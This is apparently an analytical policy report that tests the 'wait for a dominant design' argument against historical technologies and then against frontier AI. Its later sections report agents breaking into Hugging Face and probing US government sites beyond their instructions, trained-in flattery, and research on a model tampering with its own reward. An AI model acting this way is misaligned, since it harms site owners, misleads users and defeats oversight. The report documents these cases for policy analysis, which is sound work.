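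That limit, which the FCC adopted largely to protect the stations, turned the process into a contest in signal compression. There were 23 proposals in 1988, but most dropped out or merged. Experts thought an all-digital system was about a decade away. General Instrument, which few had taken seriously, submitted one on the last day for entries, in June 1990. Within a year every remaining competitor except NHK had gone digital too.

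The FCC adopted a digital television standard in December 1996, and stations began regular digital broadcasts in 1998. Europe dropped HD-MAC in 1993. Japan started digital high-definition broadcasts in 2000 and shut down its analogue high-definition service in 2007, so early adopters had to replace or convert their expensive sets.

The slower process clearly produced a better system, but its success is a weak argument for waiting in general. Farrell and Shapiro call HDTV seriously flawed even as a single data point, because the Americans chose later and would have had better technology to choose from whatever procedure they used. They also think the contest was biased towards expensive designs, since laboratory tests could measure picture quality but not future manufacturing costs. Each station also received a second channel, although the spectrum might have been worth more to mobile phone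 users.

The FCC set a limit that every design had to meet, announced a closing date and tested the entries before anyone could sell them. It didn't follow the waiting rule, because it acted before buyers had settled on one design. Its approach was closer to a performance standard combined with a competition.

The American colour television standard that HDTV replaced shows that a second attempt at a standard can last. It replaced the FCC's mistaken 1950 choice in 1953 and was technically worse than the systems Europe developed about 15 years later, but full-power American stations kept broadcasting it until June 2009. Congress set aside $1.5 billion for coupons towards converter boxes so that people with old sets could keep using them, and later had to add more.

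### Steam boilers

Delay in both of those cases left people with inferior phone service or a worse television picture, but with steam boilers it killed passengers. High-pressure boilers were standard on the steamboats of the Mississippi and its tributaries by the 1820s because they were light, cheap and powerful, but they sometimes exploded. In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions on American steamboats since 1816, which had killed more than 2,500 people.

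For years engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded, and some blamed explosive gases that supposedly formed inside them. In 1830 the Treasury gave the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia money for experiments, one of the first federal grants for research. The institute's reports, complete by 1836, discredited the gas theory and pointed to ordinary causes such as excess pressure, low water, poor materials and careless operation. The institute also proposed a law with specific tests. The government had prepared before setting rules, much as Winter and Bullock recommend for AI. The preparation worked, but Congress ignored most of the results.

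The Steamboat Act of 1838 followed two disasters that spring and summer. It required an inspection of each boiler every six months but did not specify what the inspector should test or what a boiler had to withstand. It also required owners to hire skilled engineers but did not define skill. Otherwise, Congress relied on the courts. In a lawsuit over an explosion, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. Dickinson lists nearly the same presumption among the tools courts could use for AI accidents.

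It didn't stop the explosions. One possible reason is that victims were often poor or far from home, and another is that an owner whose boat had blown up had less money to pay damages. Traffic was also growing, so deaths might have risen even if each boat had become safer. Still, those 14 years of inspection without criteria and liability with a reversed burden of proof are a discouraging precedent for relying mainly on lawsuits to control a fast-moving, dangerous technology.

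The Steamboat Act of 1852 was much more specific. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure, which generally couldn't exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats needed better safety valves, and engineers and pilots needed licences, which inspectors could revoke. By one tally, boiler explosions killed about 1,150 people in the five years to 1852 and about 220 in the five years from 1854. Chance may explain some of this drop, because 1852 was an especially bad year that had pushed Congress to act, but it is unlikely to explain all of a fall of about 80%.

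The late rule was also affordable. Western steamboats lasted only about five years on average, so owners would soon have replaced most of the fleet anyway, and the pressure test required them to find weak boilers but let them keep the high-pressure design. However, the law covered only passenger vessels, and it didn't prevent the worst accident. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded with returning Union soldiers and running on a patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people.

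Regulation of boilers on land came much later. These boilers powered factories and heated buildings, and hundreds exploded each year. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and then detailed construction rules, and other states began to write their own. Manufacturers might now have to build a different boiler for every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 and produced its first national boiler code, the 1914 edition, which states and cities gradually wrote into law.

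This history only partly fits the sequence that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, from practice to private standard to law. Engineers had known for decades most of what the code required. But a state law came before the private standard, and the prospect of conflicting laws pushed the industry to agree on one.

### Cars

The car comes closest to a direct test of the waiting rule. Utterback judged that its design had settled by the mid-1920s, with the all-steel closed body. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, and well over a million Americans died on the roads between those dates.

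It is hard to estimate how many lives an earlier car safety law would have saved. In 1921, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By 1966 the rate had fallen by more than three quarters, to about 5.5, without any federal safety standards for cars. Better roads, driver licensing, traffic signals, medical care and improvements by carmakers all contributed. Annual deaths still rose, from about 13,000 to about 51,000, because people drove much more.

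For the first part of this period, regulators wouldn't have known what to require, because researchers didn't work out until the 1940s and 1950s how to protect people in a crash by holding them in place and spreading the force over the body. After that, ignorance is a poor excuse for not regulating. Ford sold a package of safety options in 1956, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other companies use the patent. Yet most new American cars still had rigid steering columns that could spear the driver in a head-on crash.

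The first federal safety standards, which applied to cars built from January 1968, required seat belts, steering columns that collapse under force, windscreens that hold together and brakes with a backup circuit. These requirements did not disturb the basic design, so regulators could make cars much safer while leaving the engine, body and assembly line largely alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later estimated that all its standards added about $840, in 2002 dollars, to the cost of an average 2001 car. It separately estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

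Those estimates come from the agency that writes the rules, and some economists have argued that drivers in safer cars take more risks. But the death rate kept falling, to a little over 1 per 100 million miles by the 2010s. Even if the true figures are half the agency's estimates, late regulation was worth its cost.

The standards didn't require owners to retrofit cars already on the road. Someone with an older car could bolt in a lap belt fairly cheaply if the floor had suitable anchor points. Replacing the steering column with a collapsible one was impractical, so the public had to wait more than a decade for the old cars to wear out. Installing belts also didn't ensure that people used them. Only about one driver in nine wore one in the early 1980s, before states began to make it compulsory in 1984.

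In American car safety, delay has been at least as hard to undo as regulation. Under one of the rules, most 1974 models wouldn't start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring the device, so the mistake lasted about a year. The delay in requiring airbags took much longer to correct. The government first proposed a rule for automatic protection in 1969, withdrew a later version in 1981 and lost in the Supreme Court in 1983. Airbags weren't in every new car until the late 1990s.

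### Light-water reactors

Carmakers can change a steering column without changing the rest of the car. Reactors are a harder case because the choice of coolant determines which accidents are possible.

Cabral and Kretschmer summarize Robin Cowan's 1990 history of the choice of nuclear reactor technology. In the late 1950s there were about a dozen reactor technologies, and the main contenders used ordinary ("light") water, heavy water, or gas with graphite. None looked clearly best. The US Navy had already picked light water for submarines, where a compact reactor is especially useful. Its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, and the first large American civilian power station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, grew out of the naval programme. By the mid-1960s, when power companies were ordering reactors in large numbers, light water was too far ahead for its rivals to catch up.

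A light-water reactor packs a lot of heat into a small core, which suited submarines but created a safety problem on land. Even after the chain reaction stops, radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of full power. If a large pipe breaks, the pressurized water flashes into steam and escapes, and without replacement water the fuel can begin to melt within minutes. A small reactor's containment building might hold the molten fuel. But in the mid-1960s, as manufacturers sold reactors several times larger than the first ones, government advisers concluded that they could no longer count on containment. Safety then depended on the emergency cooling system working.

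Nobody had shown that emergency cooling would work in a nuclear reactor. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break instead of reaching the mock core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) replied that the model was too small to resemble a real reactor, but it issued interim criteria in June 1971. The following January it opened hearings that ran for 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Some of the government's own researchers testified that the evidence was inadequate. The final rule, issued around the start of 1974, lowered the permitted peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious calculations.

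By then about 40 American reactors were running and many more were on order or under construction. Changing the coolant was no longer possible, so the AEC could only make companies add equipment, reduce power or prove that the existing systems were good enough. It was arguing about how to manage a hazard that came with a decision made in the early 1950s by people with a different purpose. Puffert observes that the economists who developed the idea of lock-in were most interested in cases like this, where lock-in happens before anyone knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

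Larger tests with nuclear fuel began in late 1978 and suggested that emergency cooling would work better than the cautious calculations had assumed. The cooling still failed at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The pumps came on, but operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of water, and about half the core melted. The containment held and the accident killed no one directly, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

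Light water reactors may have been inferior to other technologies, a view Cowan reports, but the alternatives were never used at the same scale, so their faults had less chance to appear. Britain chose advanced gas-cooled reactors, whose cores heat up more slowly in an accident. The first one it ordered, Dungeness B, took from 1965 to 1983 to produce electricity. Britain's worst reactor accident, the Windscale fire of 1957, had also happened in a gas-cooled graphite reactor. The case shows that an early choice can fix which safety problems an industry will have to live with, long before a regulator knows enough to examine them, but it doesn't establish that the world picked the wrong reactor.

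### Rules that missed their target

Opponents of early regulation often cite Britain's Locomotives Act 1865, which required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, carrying a red flag and warning people with horses. It also limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) argues that the law deprived the public of the benefits of faster travel and addressed a danger, loss of control, that was more typical of horses. It adds that people had learned to expect slow vehicles, so more of them were hurt when Parliament repealed the rule in 1896.

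The last claim would be important if true, because it would mean that a cautious rule can make a technology more dangerous later, but the article gives no accident figures to support it. The law was also less foolish in 1865 than it looks now, because Parliament wrote it for steam traction engines, which weighed several tons, damaged roads and frightened horses. In 1878, eight years before Karl Benz patented his car, Parliament relaxed the rule, dropping the general requirement for a flag and cutting the distance to 20 yards.

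The definition was so broad that it covered light motor cars when they appeared, and Parliament took about a decade to exempt them. How much this harmed the British car industry is uncertain, because there were few cars to regulate before the mid-1890s. Makers of steam vehicles had a stronger complaint, because they had been restricted for 30 years. Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later.

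Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as a failed prediction. Record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of copies, while makers of the recorders wanted to sell them without being sued. Congress wrote their bargain into law. Each digital audio recorder had to contain a circuit that allowed a copy of an original but blocked copies of that copy, and manufacturers paid a royalty of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media.

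The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 defined recorders in a way that excluded general-purpose computers, which people soon used to copy music. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because it took its music from a computer's hard drive. The Act's detailed design requirement therefore applied to digital tape recorders, which few consumers bought, but not to the computers and portable players that transformed the music business.

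The Act is still in force, which supports the view that statutes are hard to change once passed, but it has done little damage because it applies to almost nothing. A rule that is too narrow mostly wastes the effort of writing it, and perhaps the political will to write a better one. The 1865 Act, which was too broad, kept useful machines off the road until Parliament acted. For a legislator who is unsure what is coming, a rule that is too narrow is the less harmful mistake as long as the harm it fails to prevent is tolerable, as lost record sales were for people outside the record business.

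### How far the cases can be trusted

People remember these stories because something dramatic happened, and advocates pick the ones that suit them. Opponents of early rules cite the red flag much more often than supporters of specific ones cite the boiler test. GSM is much better known than TD-SCDMA. Undramatic successes, such as a modest rule that prevented an accident, are hardly recorded at all. Counting failures on each side therefore gives no usable estimate of how often early rules are wrong.

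Researchers lack better data even for compatibility standards, which they have studied most. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) compare market competition, negotiation, following a dominant player and using converters between systems. They find that theory explains the trade-offs but that there is little systematic evidence on which path works best. To test properly whether better technologies still win when others get an early lead, researchers would need cases in which the lead was assigned at random, and such cases are rare.

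The successes of the patient American approach to phones and television don't carry over to safety. Customers wanted more capacity and sharper pictures, and competing companies supplied them. Steamboat owners also competed hard for decades, but on speed and price, and their boilers kept exploding. By waiting, the FCC also learned more about which television system was best, while Congress in 1852 acted on causes of explosions that the Franklin Institute had largely identified 16 years earlier.

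The safety cases can't prove that earlier rules would have worked either. The 1838 Act came early enough to save thousands of people but was too vague to do so. A car safety law in 1926 might have locked in a useless requirement. The cases do suggest, though the sample is small and hand-picked, that a rule's form matters about as much as its date. Japan's HDTV policy and the Audio Home Recording Act were tied to a particular device and became outdated. The 1852 pressure test and the FCC's 6 MHz limit set conditions that many designs could meet, and they remained useful when new designs appeared.

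These cases also suggest that the harm from regulating late depends heavily on how long the product lasts and how much of the design has to change to remove the hazard. Steamboats wore out in about five years, and their owners could replace a bad boiler. Cars stayed on the road for a decade or more, but engineers could add most of the protection without redesigning the car from scratch. Many of the light-water reactors from the early 1970s were still running half a century later, with the same coolant.

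## Whether frontier AI has settled on a design

A frontier AI system, like a nuclear reactor, has layers that change at different speeds. The waiting rule depends on a design settling and on officials being able to tell when it has, and these premises may therefore hold for one layer but not for another.

| Layer | What has stayed the same | What changed in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Transformers built around attention | Cheaper substitutes for some of the attention |
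| Training pipeline | Pretraining, then post-training | Much more reinforcement learning, then faster gains from pretraining again |
| Reasoning during use | Models produce answers one token at a time | Models spend far more computation before they answer |
| Agents and tools | Software runs the model in a loop and carries out its requests | A shared protocol for tools spread, and the software became more important |
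| Business model | Companies sell access over the internet | Open-weight rivals followed within months at lower prices |

### The network

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its core operation, attention, combines each token with information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones.

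OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they build their best models, so the evidence comes mainly from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues 102 models, from GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. One of them, xLSTM, uses no attention, but it has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

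Developers have converged on some details too. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Mistral's Large 3, both released in 2025, use nearly the same design.

Developers agree less about attention itself. When a text doubles in length, standard attention needs roughly four times as much computation to compare its tokens, which is a burden for an agent that has to reread a long record of its own actions. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from autumn 2025, replace attention in three of every four layers with an operation that takes less computation and keeps a running summary of the text. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 layers that work in a similar way and six with attention.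 These are fairly small models, but Nvidia used the same hybrid approach for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. DeepSeek kept attention throughout V3.2 but had each token attend to only a selection of earlier ones.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, replaced full attention in most layers of its M1 model with an operation that needs less computation. Four months later it returned to full attention in M2, because it had found that such substitutes did worse on difficult multi-step reasoning. Car manufacturers were in a similar position after petrol engines had won, when they were still trying out cylinder layouts.

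### From larger pretraining to longer reasoning

The outline of the training pipeline has hardly changed. Developers choose data, pretrain a base model to predict it, and then shape the model's behaviour in post-training. But the step that contributes most to progress has changed twice since 2024.

Until then, most gains came from pretraining with more data and computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) calls this the pretraining paradigm and explains that it suited regulators because researchers could roughly predict a model's performance from its training data and computation, and because only a few companies could afford enough chips. But by January 2025, Caputo saw growing evidence that the paradigm was ending. Several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and the supply of good training text was limited.

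Developers had by then found another way to improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and training makes the patterns behind successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Users can often get better answers by paying for more computation when they use these models.

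In January 2025, DeepSeek showed unusually clearly how much a model can improve without any change to its pretraining. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model of V3, without first training it on worked examples, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For V3.2, released that December, DeepSeek spent more than a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining.

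*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test. Those scores correspond to geometric-average probabilities of about 37% and 40% for the correct token.

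Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from post-training and reasoning.

These gains were uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The exception was a programming test that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not emphasized in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and explicit reasoning within the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

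Progress in pretraining then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. There were good reasons in January 2025 to conclude that pretraining was nearly exhausted, but the pace changed about 13 months later.

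The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, and that broader capability indexes show no matching break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra reasoning, so a capability index could rise steadily while pretraining stalls and then recovers.

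In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems and then used computing power it already had. If so, the recent pace could be temporary catching up. But pretraining would still have become a major source of progress again, after many people thought they had finished with it.

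A settled pipeline would also require settled data, which is the part outsiders can see least. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of open model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 and public datasets from each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than SB 1047's threshold, and they caution that data quality may matter less for big models. They also think architectural work was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, which their comparison doesn't capture.

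Still, published model designs could make frontier AI look more settled than it is if much of the progress comes from data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. An official can download one of these models and inspect its layers, but can't find out exactly what data went into training it.

### Agents and their tools

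An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model act. The model requests an action, such as searching the web or running a program. The harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. This loop has changed little, and developers increasingly connect agents to tools in the same way.

That connection is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic proposed. *AI 산업의 발전 단계에 대한 진단과 함의*, Bong's Korean assessment of the AI industry's stage of development, describes it as quickly becoming the standard interface. Within eight months of its release, about 37,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked the project. But it is a compatibility standard, so two agents can use it to reach the same tools while differing completely in which actions they need permission for.

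The rest of the harness is still changing, and it can greatly affect what a model achieves. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, while frontier models scored below 1%. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

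The rise within eight months is remarkable either way, but the gap of almost 30 points between the setups is more relevant to whether the design has settled. It shows that a developer can considerably change what a system does without changing the model. Officials who wait for model architectures to converge could miss this source of change.

### The business model

Ferràs-Hernández, Nylund and Brem (2023) predicted in *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence* that AI's dominant design would depend on business models as much as on technology, and that the winning business model would include AI as a service. So far this has held up well. The leading companies run their models on computers they control or rent, and sell access by subscription or by the token.

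It is less clear whether they can keep doing this profitably. By Bong's figures, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, against estimated revenue of $4.5 billion. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put its annualized revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. But they also describe a growing fear that capable open-weight models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would destroy the leading companies' margins.

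Closed and open-weight models are close enough to make that fear plausible. According to Mozilla, closed models took the top four places on one widely used index in September 2026, and open-weight models took the next four. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60% as much. In Utterback's model, a shift to price competition is a sign that a design has settled. But AI developers are competing on price while still making large improvements every few months, so officials can't rely on falling prices alone to tell them that a design has settled.

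### Has a design already won?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the best argument that frontier AI has settled on a design. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he grants that modern AI uses a variety of methods, but argues that they mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. On this view, reasoning models and agents refine a design that won years ago, much as later cars refined the Model T. Transformers also easily pass the test of appearing in more than half of new products, at least among large language models.

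The state of the industry, rather than the network architecture, suggests that frontier AI hasn't yet settled on a design. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, quoted by the Indian investment firm Marcellus, calls the present a period of "structured ferment". He argues that nobody knows yet whether transformers will prove dominant or be one branch among several, and that the usual collapse in the number of firms hasn't happened. Bong's investment figures support the last point. More than 75% of AI venture capital deals in 2025 were for early-stage companies, so new firms were still entering in large numbers.

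AI's rapid progress also seems to be a sign that the field has not settled on a design, since Anderson and Tushman found that most technical progress in the industries they studied came before a dominant design emerged. But those industries are an imperfect guide, because the computing power used for AI has grown so fast that even a fixed design could improve quickly.

Bong takes a position between the two that fits the evidence better than either. Bong's strongest candidate for a dominant design is the combination of transformers, large-scale pretraining and scaling laws, with many products built on top. Bong judges that the industry is just short of settling on this foundation, and expects it to do so in two to three years if computing becomes more efficient, official standards appear, supplies of chips and power stabilize, and companies find reliable ways to earn money.

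Those conditions seem too demanding for the architecture alone, since companies could keep losing money on transformers for years without anyone finding a better network. The transformer is probably the dominant family of designs for now. But Bong's caution is reasonable for whole AI systems, because developers are still making major changes to the training pipeline and the harness.

If a transformer-based design is already dominant, the rule of waiting for a dominant design no longer supports delaying AI regulation. People who cite the rule against regulation could reply that the training pipeline or the harness is what counts, but they would then need to explain why those layers will settle on a design. The record since 2024 gives little reason to expect that soon.

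### Why officials may not recognize the moment

As with the car, a dominant design is easiest to identify in retrospect. A future historian could date the transformer's dominance to 2017, when researchers introduced it, to 2020, when GPT-3 showed what a very large one could do, or to 2022, when ChatGPT made it a mass product.

Lakhani compares AI with the car industry in 1926 and says that nobody living through that period could see the shakeout coming. By Utterback's figures, the shakeout had begun about three years earlier, and the closed steel body had already prevailed. If Lakhani is right about how things looked at the time, people in the industry had not recognized a change that was largely over.

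AI is also hard for officials to watch because leading developers keep their methods secret. Officials can study open-weight models instead, but these lag behind the frontier. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, 2026, and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures compare benchmark scores, so an open-weight model may reach the same score by a different method. Developers of open-weight models could all converge on a design that the leaders had already abandoned.

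Written standards have a similar limitation. Someone who wrote a 2019 report on AI standards noted, in a comment on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues, that standards seldom shape what leading developers do. A new standard is therefore evidence that a practice has spread, but the most advanced developers may no longer follow that practice.

The same commenter suggested a more useful signal, a regular survey of experts on how mature various safety practices are and which ones most need a standard. Officials could learn from it when experts agreed on, say, how to test a model for dangerous abilities, which might happen while the models were still changing. The survey wouldn't show when a product design had settled.

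### Could AI research keep the design from settling?

AI developers increasingly use their own models to find new designs, work that earlier industries left to human engineers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, probably in large part because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's explanation.

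Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times experimental computing power, then with the same computing power, finding improvements twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times the labour because the easiest discoveries come first.

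The speed-up has a competing explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, its speed-up would be a sign of convergence on OpenAI's method rather than of AI opening up new designs.

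Even if AI is responsible for faster research, that research need not replace the existing design. AI agents are best suited to work they can test cheaply and automatically, such as trying different mixtures of training data, which mostly refines the existing design. A new architecture is harder to test. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the advantages of some methods may appear only in very large training runs, and that shortages of computing power could still slow AI-assisted research later. Existing hardware may also favour the transformer, because developers have invested heavily in chips and memory that suit it.

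Pachocki, however, thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. AI could also make it easier to switch designs by rewriting the software around a model, which would weaken one of the usual causes of lock-in. The transformer could plausibly last for some years while the layers around it keep changing, but a sudden change of architecture is more likely than it would be if only humans did the research.

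Changes in the surrounding layers may be enough to disrupt regulation. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and the break METR identified in the pretraining trend came 17 months later. California has given its agency about 16 months just to work out how to select AI auditors. If officials began that work only once the training pipeline appeared to have settled, developers could change the pipeline again before the first audit.

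## Which safety properties of AI become fixed, and how soon

Developers replace frontier AI models quickly, which makes the models hard to audit but also gives developers frequent chances to fix them. If a new model replaces the old one every few months, developers may be able to correct a safety problem long after a design has settled, as the waiting rule assumes.

Whether regulators can wait depends on the safety property. A developer can change some properties by retraining its models, or just by running them differently. Others involve so many companies that no single company can change much alone. Nobody can take back a model that people around the world have downloaded.

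### Internet access during training

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that safety practices stay easy to change. In July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools.

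A second halt followed in September, when OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Condon's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that in one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by October 23 the company had resumed reinforcement learning, after tightening its security and barring internet access for frontier training. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

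OpenAI changed a deployment norm, a customary way of running models, within about three months of the first incident, though no law required it to. This case counts against the claim that AI practices lock in quickly.

However, OpenAI says the change brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. OpenAI can also reverse the decision as quickly as it made it. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the restriction depends on OpenAI's own judgment and doesn't bind any other developer.

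OpenAI's reasons for the restriction suggest it could last a while. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) lists them as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. OpenAI can work on the first two itself, but the third depends on everyone who runs a website.

The restriction also covers only training. OpenAI's products still search the web for their users, many of whom rely on this for their work. Withdrawing internet access from those products would be much harder than from a laboratory.

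### Learned flattery

Language models tend to agree with users, praise their work and abandon correct answers when challenged. They learn this partly from human ratings. People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

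Even a slight bias among the raters can become a strong habit. A preference model typically gives each answer a score, and calculates the chance that a rater will prefer one answer to another as

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between their scores. Suppose that agreeing with the user adds 0.25 to an answer's score. An agreeable answer will then beat an equally good disagreeable one only 56% of the time. But training rewards the higher score rather than a faithful copy of the raters' mixed choices, so with enough training the model could agree almost every time. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found such a bias in real ratings. Agreement with the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred.

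A developer can quickly cause and undo excessive flattery in a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it after three days. OpenAI could do this because it still had the previous version and ran the model on its own computers.

The underlying tendency to flatter is harder to remove. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, OpenAI measured a rate of 14.5% for GPT-4o and less than 6% for GPT-5, which it released that August. Later training removed more than half of the flattery, but not all.

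Retraining may also leave related behaviors in place. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery. In rare cases the model then tampered with its own reward. Retraining it to stop flattering made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. The setup was artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often a commercial model would behave this way, but it is a reason not to assume that the underlying problem is fixed once the visible behavior stops.

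The main obstacle to removing flattery is probably that people like it. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users protested at losing the older model's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The model stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

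If officials wait to regulate flattery, developers will therefore still know how to reduce it. They are less certain to want to, because a company that trains its model to disagree with users may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Dangerous knowledge in the training data

Retraining is less effective at removing knowledge from a model. Post-training can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but much of the relevant knowledge stays in its weights, and someone who has those weights can train the refusals away. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

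In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological threats, then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

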